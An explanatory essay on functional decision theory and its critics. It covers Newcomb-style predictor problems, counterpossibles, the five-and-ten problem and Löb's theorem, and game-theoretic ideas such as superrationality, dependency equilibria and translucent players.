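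In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026), 1,000 agents run the same deterministic program and can't communicate. Each can do nothing or pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, each agent who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000, but volunteers get nothing. If the agents all have the same observations, they all do the same thing, so either everyone loses $1 or everyone gets $0. EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend not volunteering.

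If each agent has a different number from 1 to 1,000, EDT and CDT agents still don't volunteer. Loops tentatively concludes that FDT agents who choose single acts would treat agents with other numbers as independent and also do nothing. FDT agents who choose policies do much better. They choose the best policy without taking their own numbers into account, and that policy has exactly one agent volunteer. Evaluated this way, it is worth about $999,000 to each of them. If the agents had no numbers but could randomise, their best policy would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, which is worth about $992,000.

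But 1,000 policies are equally good, one for each possible volunteer, and FDT doesn't specify how to choose among them. Agents running the same program will break the tie the same way, but agents who merely all follow FDT may not. If number 1's program picks number 2 as the volunteer and number 2's program picks number 1, neither volunteers. If the 1,000 programs broke the tie in unrelated ways, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody volunteered. So to cooperate in this way, agents need a shared convention as well as a shared decision theory. Loops also observes that an agent who already knows she will be the volunteer has a reason not to adopt FDT.

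### The bomb

The best-known objection to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In its main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it forecast that she would take the right one. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it forecast she would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left. She has a happy life, she is the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict her choices again.

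EDT and CDT both recommend going right and paying the $100, while FDT recommends going left, where the bomb is. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. If she is an agent who goes left, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and placed no bomb, so her expected loss is D divided by a trillion trillion. If she goes right, she loses $100. Going left is better as long as D is less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

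MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle that every decision theory should respect. The principle is that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome.

Abram Demski, who has worked on theories like FDT, defends it in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He evaluates a choice by the probabilities that held before the forecast. By those probabilities, an agent who goes left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of saving $100. He thinks objecting to the one case in which she burns is like objecting to a bet at excellent odds because it happened to lose. MacAskill had already questioned the use of prior beliefs. He argued that a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski agrees, and says the best policy under her prior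 beliefs is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer.

This answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with gambling is weaker. A gambler who has lost can't take back her bet, whereas the agent in front of the bomb hasn't yet chosen and can still avoid it by paying $100.

Wei Dai, also commenting on the essay, points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, her choice shows only what the agent does when there is no bomb. The best policy would then be to go left when the box is empty and right when it holds a bomb, and the objection would fail. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

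Dai thinks that in that version she can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she chooses, and if she is the person, going left will kill her. Someone who cares only about herself should therefore go right. Dai's own theory can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". He regards this as a possible flaw in a theory for humans, who may well be selfish in this way, but not in a theory for artificial agents, because he sees no reason to make them selfish.

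### Predictors that know little about the agent

MacAskill also argues that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. Or it could paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. Neither predictor runs or models her algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT treats the prediction as merely correlated with her choice and recommends two-boxing. Neal also suspects that FDT recommends two-boxing when the predictor sorts people into categories. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

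The best reply is to accept the result. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post by a decision theorist, argues that a Scot who one-boxes against the nationality predictor is making a mistake, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box because she is Scottish, and she could have taken the other thousand as well. Demski also accepts that FDT should two-box against some weak predictors, but he thinks a person's decision may be linked to those of others in her group. Suppose a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they heard as children, and she is one of them. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, theirs might have too. The threshold for one-boxing is again an increase of 0.001 in the probability of a full box. Whether a tenth of Scots would make that much difference depends on how the predictor uses its data.

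One-boxers also get rich when the predictor checks only nationality and rewards Scots, because most one-boxers in this example are Scottish. A supporter of FDT who recommends two-boxing there can't defend one-boxing elsewhere just by pointing to how rich one-boxers are. She has to show that the money depends on their choosing one box, and not on some other fact about them.

### Sharp jumps and foreign calculators

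Another objection concerns the distinction between predictions and mere correlations. MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing here, as it recommends smoking in the lesion case. Suppose instead that the condition works through an intermediary, who checks for it and fills the boxes of people who have it. If the intermediary counts as a predictor, FDT recommends one-boxing. One could make the intermediary more sophisticated in tiny steps, from something barely aware of what it is doing to a full simulator, and at some step FDT's recommendation would change. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small physical difference could matter so much.

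Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such thresholds, because a tiny change can make one option overtake another. *Pragmatic FDT* makes this more precise by weighting each possible match between the agent and the predictor by the probability that it is real. Let q be her credence that the forecast mirrors her decision, and assume that otherwise the contents of the box don't depend on her choice at all. One-boxing is then better than two-boxing by

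q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so she should one-box if q is above 0.001. Near that point the two options are almost equally good, and it hardly matters that the recommendation flips. This is a satisfying answer if there is a fact about whether the forecast mirrors her decision and she is merely unsure of it.

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the two calculators compute different functions. If it means the opposite, they compute the same function in different notations. The calculators' inner workings don't determine which description is correct, and the same goes for an agent and a predictor. A looser definition, on which any suitable relabelling is enough, creates a different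 problem. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

*Pragmatic FDT* responds by giving up the search for a definition. An agent begins with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her decision-making under some relabelling, and departs from CDT only if she can find a match, test it and gain by acting on it. The foreign calculator qualifies easily, since anyone can add or remove a minus sign, but the economy doesn't, because nobody can describe the match or use it. She might run randomised trials to check whether a supposed predictor tracks decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene.

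This makes FDT much easier to apply, but also makes the right choice depend on what the agent can detect. The post accepts that two agents facing the same predictor may rightly choose differently because only one has discovered how it works. Demski would prefer an account of when two systems run the same computation. He thinks people need one anyway to decide which physical systems are conscious, but he admits that its absence is a big challenge for FDT.

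### Good dispositions and rational acts

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* sums up FDT in the slogan "be the kind of agent it would be best to be". Schwarz thinks this is where the theory goes wrong. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

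Schwarz's simplest example is a person who has done something that would ruin her if it came out. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting how people react will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because someone who refuses is unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. It would have been useful to be known as someone who refuses, but "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the demand has arrived. He adds that refusing gets its high value under FDT from scenarios in which nobody blackmails her, so she has nothing to refuse. He concedes that he can't prove his judgement from premises that both sides accept.

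Schwarz also thinks an agent can get the benefits of refusing or cooperating without FDT, by caring about different things. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay under CDT. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other gets ten. A twin who minds the other's years as much as her own counts two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so under CDT staying silent is at least as good whatever the other does. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

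MacAskill suggests another way to keep the distinction, which is to apply CDT separately to acts and to kinds of character. It may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, because others can tell and will treat that person better, even though defecting is the right act. Demski answers that the distinction doesn't remove the conflict. A good decision procedure should lead to good policies, and good policies should lead to good acts, but a CDT agent would often choose to build a successor that didn't use CDT.

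Schwarz's strangest example is about a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended remaining childless, his father would probably have had no children, so under FDT the man should have some. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life. One reader of Schwarz's post objected that FDT at least makes it more likely that the man exists. For an FDT supporter, his existence plays the same role as the million dollars in the transparent box. But in this case nobody has predicted his choice or offered him anything for it, and he has to accept a miserable life merely because his father used the same theory.

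Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection that FDT agents try to choose things that are already settled. If the world is deterministic, they argue, an agent can perform only one act in any decision, yet a CDT agent still has to imagine performing the others. An FDT agent similarly imagines her decision function giving other outputs, although it can give only one. They conclude that anyone who denies that an agent controls her function's output must also deny that she controls her act. Schwarz rejects the comparison. He argues that a CDT agent who imagines taking one box is imagining an event that could have happened, in a world where her decision procedure recommends it, whereas an FDT agent has to imagine that a mathematical truth is false.

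## What would follow if a fixed computation gave another answer

Schwarz is right that an FDT agent has to suppose something impossible. If her decision function returns "one-box", it does so as a matter of logic, yet to evaluate two-boxing she has to ask what would have happened if it had returned "two-box". Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

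Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the usual one, doesn't help. On this theory, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the worlds most like ours among the possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true whatever C is. So it counts as true that if the agent's function had returned "two-box", the opaque box would have been empty, and also that it would have been full. Timothy Williamson defends the view that all counterpossibles (counterfactuals with impossible antecedents) are true. Other philosophers think that some are plainly false, and work on logics for counterpossibles continues, for instance in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

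Besides a logic, an FDT agent needs the graph of what depends on her output, which the FDT formula takes as given. Soares and Levinstein say that a full statement of FDT requires a theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of when two algorithms are similar.

She might try to avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares find that this doesn't help, because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To keep the forecast consistent with her act, she must imagine the predictor forecasting as though her actual function behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

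### The five-and-ten problem

A simple example shows how this can mislead an agent. A program A can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table, and its payoff U is the value of the bill it takes. A has access to its own code and to the rules that determine the payoff. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff" and acts on what it finds. The "if" is the one used in ordinary mathematics, so the statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false.

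Suppose that the program looks for a proof of this statement, S:

(if A = 5, then U = 5) and (if A = 10, then U = 0)

The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it will find a proof of S and take the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

The explanation depends on Löb's theorem. An essay in Inference recounts that Martin Löb proved it in answer to the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. The theorem applies to any formal theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs, such as standard arithmetic. If the theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. The theory can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one would expect a sound theory to prove it for every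 statement.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The theory can then prove that if L is provable, S is true. It can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical, so it can prove S. By the starting assumption, S is then true. This argument shows that if L is provable, S is true, which is equivalent to L. The theory can carry out the argument itself, so it proves L, and from L it proves S.

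The theorem applies to the two bills as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true as well, because its first part is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The theory can follow this reasoning, because it can describe the program's code.
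5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

The statement that taking the $10 leads to $0 is true, but only because the program never takes the $10. Researchers call such a proof spurious. If the program had instead looked for a proof that the $10 was better and the $5 worth nothing, the same argument would have led it to take the $10 for an equally bad reason.

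*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a starker example of the mistake. An agent can drink coffee, which is worth 1, or kill herself, which is worth −100. Her rule is to kill herself if she can prove that she will, and to drink coffee otherwise. By Löb's theorem, she can prove that she will kill herself, so she does. Her rule wrongly treats a proof that she will do something as a reason to do it.

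The design that fails comes from a reasonable idea, which is to work out what each act would lead to and take the best one. Some readers find the problem artificial. *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* retells it as a story about a car choosing a route, and one reader objected that the car's builders can't have been trying to make it pick a route at all. Only certain designs do fail, and *pitfalls with proofs* explains that an agent is vulnerable if it is willing to go along with proofs about what it will do. But the failure shows that the "if" of ordinary mathematics can't express "would lead to" for an agent that can reason about its own code.

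### Repairs and what they cost

The standard fix is the "chicken rule". The program first looks for a proof that it won't take some available act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. A reply in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* stresses the underlying point that proving A = 5 is different from taking the $5.

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. The program can easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, it could combine the two and prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so it would have proved something false, which can't happen if its axioms are sound. But the program must never be able to predict its own choice, however obvious, and must search further for proofs about its acts than for proofs about payoffs. If its axioms are faulty, it may do something terrible just because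 it has proved that it won't.

The chicken rule fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses and her axioms are inconsistent. Her axioms are consistent, so crossing is safe. Suppose she can prove that the bridge will blow up if she crosses. Then she will stay put unless she also proves something that makes her cross, such as that she won't cross, which triggers the chicken rule. But if she crosses after proving that she won't, her axioms are inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if she can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it does. By Löb's theorem, she can prove this, so she never crosses.

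Another idea is to trust short proofs. It takes only a few steps to prove that the $10 bill pays $10, while the spurious proof has to go through Löb's theorem. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that such differences in proof length could separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which the conjecture gives the wrong answer. The theory proves that act 1 would bring the agent 0 and can't prove otherwise, so the conditional counts as genuine under the conjecture. But the proof relies on the agent taking act 1 if the theory were inconsistent, as in Troll Bridge, and choosing an act can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

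An agent could also act at random on rare occasions, so that every act has some chance of happening and she can learn what it leads to. This would occasionally cause a disaster, and it also changes her answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees her usual choice but not her random ones. If she usually one-boxes, the opaque box is full and she gets $1,000,000. On the rare occasions when she takes both boxes, she gets $1,001,000, so she switches to two-boxing. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. She now usually gets $1,000, and gets nothing when she one-boxes at random, so she keeps two-boxing.

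### Taylor's argument against FDT

In October 2026 Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), argued in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that no repair of this kind will make FDT work, because the counterfactuals it needs don't exist. Taylor starts from a consistent theory, such as standard arithmetic, that can prove what any program returns if it returns anything. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that a program does something it doesn't do, for instance that it returns 5 when it returns 10. The theory proves that the program returns 10, so the supposition contradicts it, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. It follows that the opaque box is both full and empty, as it was under Lewis's account.

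Taylor starts with the more cautious claim that the problem of finding the right consequences is difficult, impossible or badly posed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the problem is open but call it "technical rather than philosophical", while Taylor thinks it is also philosophical. Taylor's own, stronger view is that the problem has no answer because the question isn't well defined. Since FDT needs an answer, Taylor concludes that FDT is ill-defined. Taylor criticises only FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, and doesn't address related theories such as Dai's.

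Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied in 2017, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent has an easier task, since she only needs to know how things like a predictor's forecast would change with her output. They also regard the scenarios she imagines as tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than descriptions of other worlds. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* similarly speculates that FDT may be limited enough in scope to formalise.

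The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. They could reason about the conjecture being false because they didn't know whether it was. An FDT agent is supposed to be able to compare her options even when she is certain of what she will do, and the mathematicians' example doesn't show how. The point about scratch paper is better, because a useful fiction doesn't have to be possible, but someone still has to specify what the agent should write on the paper.

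Taylor argued earlier against these counterfactuals in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. One reader asked whether worlds where the agent chooses differently are incoherent from the agent's own point of view or only from an omniscient one, since she usually doesn't know exactly how she decides. Another reader replied with a version of the five-and-ten argument, in which the program choosing between the two bills also starts without information about which one it will take, and still goes wrong.

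The same essay proposes instead that the agent let her choice affect her beliefs about her own code. If she considers acting differently, she supposes that her programmers wrote a different program, which they could have done. The spurious proof then no longer applies, because it assumes she has her actual code.

A commenter in the *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* discussion objected that the most plausible world with different code might be very unlike ours. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the left-hand path always gives a reward of 10 and the right-hand path 5. To evaluate going right, she imagines a version of herself with a built-in exception that sends her right on this round. If a tenth of these imagined selves live in worlds with much higher rewards, then after about ten such exceptions she will come across one of them and go right in order to be that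 agent. Taylor conceded the problem but thought FDT's alternative was even stranger, since the agent must imagine that a program built to maximise her reward picks the path with the lower reward. Taylor also admitted that the proposal isn't yet a worked-out theory. Its advantage is that no contradiction prevents it from becoming one.

### Conditioning on logical facts

An agent who hasn't yet worked out what her program will return can be uncertain about it, just as she can be uncertain about a long sum. Logical EDT makes use of this uncertainty. It ranks acts by

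Value of a = Σ Cr(o | A() = a) × u(o)

where "A() = a" is the statement that her program returns a. If she thinks that the predictor has a reliable simulation of her program, she one-boxes, as under ordinary EDT. She doesn't have to suppose that anything she knows is false.

This requires credences in mathematical statements that she can't yet prove or refute. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discussed the approach and said that no satisfactory theory of such credences existed. Garrabrant and colleagues provided one, logical induction, in 2016. It revises its credences over time so that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a limited amount.

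Logical induction doesn't solve another problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised. If the program doesn't return a, a perfect reasoner gives "A() = a" a probability of zero, and the formula is undefined. An imperfect reasoner may give the statement a tiny probability, but bets on things that never happen do little to keep her conditional credences accurate. If she wrongly believes that taking the $10 bill would bring her nothing, she won't take it, so she won't discover her mistake.

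Even accurate credences can mislead an agent who conditions on her own action. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If she learns that she took the $1, she should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. An agent who conditions on taking the $1 may count the imaginary stranger's payment when she calculates what that choice is worth.

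Logical EDT also needs a rule for how much the agent should work out before choosing. Suppose she runs the predictor's program herself and finds that it returned "one-box". She then takes both boxes, like an EDT agent who can see the million. To keep her reason for one-boxing, she must either avoid this calculation or ignore its result. Logical EDT would have to specify which facts she should avoid working out or ignore.

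### Treating the graph as a modelling choice

The remaining option is to give up the idea that logic settles what would have happened. Another commenter on Taylor's essay recommends following Pearl's approach to causes. To ask what would have happened if a broken vase hadn't broken, one first deletes "the vase is broken" and everything that implies it from the list of facts, then adds "the vase isn't broken". This avoids a contradiction, but someone has to choose what to delete, and different choices can give different answers. The commenter regards this as freedom for the designer.

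The short story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) makes this approach look like common sense. A delivery robot promises to use the shortest route but launches a pizza on a path that takes an hour. The customer simulates a different launch and shows that the pizza could have arrived in 15 minutes. The robot objects that this simulation leaves out the pizzeria. A complete simulation would include the robot's own programming, which allows only the long route. The judge rules for the customer because everyone in the business plans with the limited simulation. When robots try the complete one, they only simulate themselves starting another simulation, and this repeats until the computer runs out of memory.

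Taylor accepts part of this approach. In a comment on *Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, Taylor quotes Drescher's remark that "Pearl's formalism models free will rather than mechanical choice" and suggests keeping "my action" separate from the action of the computer that embodies the agent in the graph.

Leaving the robot out works in the story because no asteroid along the route contains a model of the robot. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor does contain a model of the agent, so the analyst has to decide whether to change the model's output along with the agent's. Changing only the agent's act gives CDT's answer, and changing both gives FDT's. A supporter of FDT who calls the graph a modelling choice avoids Taylor's contradiction, but still has to justify changing both.

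Evidence can help to settle such questions for causal graphs. A causal graph implies that some quantities will be correlated and others won't, and that certain experiments will have certain results, so data can show that the graph is wrong. An agent could similarly test whether a predictor's forecasts match her program's output on many different inputs. A CDT agent would accept every result of this test and still take both boxes, because the test measures only the predictor's accuracy, on which the two rules don't differ. They differ on what would happen if the program returned something else on the same input, and nobody can run that experiment.

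## Games between players who reason alike or whose intentions show

An FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem supposes that the forecast would have been different if her output had been. Similarly, when several people choose at once, game theorists have to decide what the others would have done if one player had acted differently. They usually assume that the others would still have acted as they did. The Nash equilibrium, the central concept of the field, relies on this assumption. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by switching while the others kept to theirs. A strategy can be a single act or a lottery over acts.

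Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for the player who chooses the row. The game looks the same to the other player.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If both players were going to cooperate, either could gain 2 by defecting alone.

Strangers in separate rooms can probably defect alone. Players who reason alike may not be able to, because reasoning that leads one to defect will probably lead the other to defect too, so one player's defection is evidence of the other's. A player whose intentions show cannot count on defecting alone either, since the other player may notice her plan and respond, so her defection can cause the other's. In both cases, each player predicts the other to some extent, and the Nash test compares a player's payoff with what she would get by deviating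 alone, a payoff she is unlikely to get.

### Superrationality

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that ideal reasoners should take into account that they reason alike. He thought two perfectly rational players in the same position must choose the same strategy, just as two good mathematicians who do the same sum get the same answer. A "superrational" player assumes that the others are superrational too and will choose as she does. In the prisoner's dilemma, she therefore considers only the outcomes in which both players act alike, and she cooperates because mutual cooperation gives her 3 and mutual defection gives her 1.

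Superrational players may still end up doing different things, because the strategy they share can be a lottery. Suppose a lone defector got 10 instead of 5. If both players cooperate with probability x, each can expect

3x² + 10x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 8x − 6x²

This is highest when x is 2/3, where it comes to about 3.67, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

In Hofstadter's "platonia dilemma", superrational players must randomise. A trillionaire tells 20 people, who can't communicate, that if exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, that person will receive a billion dollars. Anyone who doesn't send one gets nothing, so under ordinary game theory all 20 send one and nobody gets the money. Superrational players each send one with probability 1/20, so the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is about 38%.

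A superrational player needs to know a lot about the other players. Against an ordinary game theorist, she should defect. *Conditions for superrationality motivated cooperation* lists what she has to believe: that the two players have compatible decision theories, form their beliefs in linked ways, and have seen compatible evidence. One participant in the discussion doubts the second requirement and thinks the players' actual beliefs should be enough.

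The fact that players reason alike doesn't explain why they should cooperate. Two followers of causal decision theory (CDT) also reason alike, and both defect. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, accepts the superrational conclusion that cooperation is rational, but objects that this kind of argument assumes it, because the argument offers no theory of rationality from which cooperation would follow. He also finds it hard to see how the argument could apply when the players' situations differ.

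### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's alternative starts from a single probability distribution over everything the players might do together. In a Nash equilibrium, one player's act carries no information about another's. Spohn drops this requirement. His distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player might perform has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

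Σ p(y | x) × u(x, y) ≥ Σ p(y | x′) × u(x′, y)

Here x is any act with positive probability under the distribution, x′ is any alternative, and y ranges over the other player's acts. The same condition must hold for the other player, so the EDT formula applies to both players at once.

These probabilities form a dependency equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma above:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
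|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/15 | 2/15 |
| Defect | 2/15 | 8/15 |

If a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 3/5, so cooperating is worth 3/5 × 3 = 1.8. If she defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/5, so defecting is worth 1/5 × 5 + 4/5 × 1 = 1.8. Neither act is better, and both players can hold these beliefs without wanting to change what they do.

Certain cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, but this is harder to show because the probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined if nobody ever defects. The EDT formula has the same gap for an agent who is already sure of her choice. Spohn fills this gap by treating certain cooperation as the limit of distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability. Suppose defection is very rare, but when one player defects, the other nearly always defects too. Cooperating is then worth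 about 3 and defecting about 1, and this remains so as the probability of defection goes to zero. *Dependency equilibria* (2024), a study of the geometry of these equilibria, proposes two other definitions to cover such boundary cases.

The economist Robert Aumann had already allowed for correlated acts in 1974. In his correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. But each player then asks whether she could do better by acting differently while the others stick to their parts. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection passes this test.

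Spohn's concept has the opposite problem, because it allows a great many outcomes. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So is every combination of acts that is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium, as Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove in a later paper also titled *Dependency Equilibria*. They take this to mean that individually rational players can always reach an outcome where no one could do better without someone else doing worse. But players can also get stuck in very bad outcomes. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each get 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. If each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, she expects nothing from either act and has no reason to change. The only lower limit that Spohn and his colleagues establish for a player's expected payoff is the amount she could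 guarantee for herself.

A dependency equilibrium shows that a set of beliefs is stable, but not that the players should hold those beliefs. A player deciding whether to cooperate still needs to estimate how the other player's act varies with her own.

### Players whose intentions show

When a player's intentions may leak, she can estimate the chance that they will. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued carries a large penalty, so suing is the dominant act. But each firm must discuss the decision with its board, and the plan may leak. Suppose each firm expects the other to sue only if it learns of a planned lawsuit. Suing is then worthwhile only if the reward exceeds the chance of a leak times the penalty. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, neither firm will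 sue if the chance of a leak is above 5%.

Halpern and Pass use the term "translucent" for players whose intentions show. Each player has beliefs about what the others will do if she carries out her plan, and separate beliefs about what they would do if she switched to another. She is rational if she expects to do at least as well by keeping her plan as by switching to any alternative, given what she believes the others would do in each case.

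Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use this idea to work out when cooperation is rational. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs the player something and gives the other player a larger benefit. A player who intends to cooperate thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she changed her mind, the other would notice with probability α and defect in response. Her options are worth:

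Cooperating: β × benefit − cost

Defecting: (1 − α) × β × benefit

Cooperating is at least as good when

α × β × benefit ≥ cost

The player should cooperate if the chance of detection, times the chance that the other cooperates, times the benefit, is at least the cost. With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and an 80% chance that the other cooperates, she should cooperate if she thinks the chance of detection is at least 25%. If the benefit is 10, 12.5% is enough. If α is zero, she should always defect, as in the standard analysis.

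This reasoning is consistent with CDT, because the player's change of plan would cause the other's response. But the other player must still be free to respond. A change of mind has no effect after both have sealed their choices, and in an anonymous experiment run over computers, players may see no sign of each other's intentions at any stage. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people in such experiments are applying beliefs from everyday life, where others often do detect their intentions, and they concede that these beliefs are "arguably inappropriate" in the laboratory. Their condition may therefore explain why people cooperate there, but it doesn't show that they have a good reason to.

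The source of the beliefs about detection also matters. Halpern and Pass show that if players may believe anything about how others would respond, assuming that everyone is rational rules out very little. It excludes an act only if the act's best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative, and the test is repeated on the acts that remain. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma passes because its best possible result is 3, while the worst possible result of defecting is 1.

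### Degrees of similarity

Players who reason alike but can't see each other need a different number. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, supply one for symmetric games, in which every player has the same options and payoffs. Their similarity value b is the probability, from one player's point of view, that another player would make the same deviation as she does. (*Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners' dilemma*, an earlier forum post, also generalises the Nash equilibrium to players who believe they are similar.) With two players, a strategy s that both follow is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

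u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b × s′ + (1 − b) × s)

The left-hand side is a player's payoff if nobody deviates. The right-hand side is her expected payoff if she switches to s′, given that the other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise stays with s.

To test mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that a player considers defecting with probability ε. She must then expect the other to defect with probability bε. Multiplying out the four possible outcomes, her expected payoff changes by

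(2 − 3b)ε − bε²

She gains 2 when she defects and the other cooperates, since she gets 5 instead of 3. She loses 3 when she cooperates and the other defects. The last term corrects for cases where both defect. It is negligible when ε is small, so a small deviation benefits her whenever 2 − 3b is positive. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable only if b is at least 2/3.

A player who considered only outright defection would set ε to 1. Her payoff would then change by 2 − 4b, so cooperation would look stable once b reached 1/2. The thresholds differ because a copied defection lowers her payoff by 3 if she is cooperating, but by 4, from 5 to 1, if she is defecting. At b = 0.6, for example, defecting outright would lower her payoff by 0.4, but defecting 10% of the time would raise it by 0.014.

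For mutual defection, suppose that she considers cooperating with probability ε. Her expected payoff changes by

(4b − 1)ε − bε²

A small deviation increases her payoff if b is above 1/4. Switching to cooperation outright changes her payoff by 3b − 1, which is positive only if b is above 1/3.

| | Counting only pure deviations | Counting randomised deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation is stable | b of at least 1/2 | b of at least 2/3 |
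| Mutual defection is stable | b of at most 1/3 | b of at most 1/4 |

If b is between 1/4 and 2/3, the only similarity equilibrium is for both players to cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b). At b = 1/2, they cooperate two-thirds of the time and get about 2.56 each. In Kundu and colleagues' example, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a copied defection lowers the player's payoff by 2 whatever she herself does, so all four thresholds are 1/2. Increasing the benefits of cooperation lowers the threshold, which falls to 1/10 if mutual cooperation yields 10 and lone defection yields 11.

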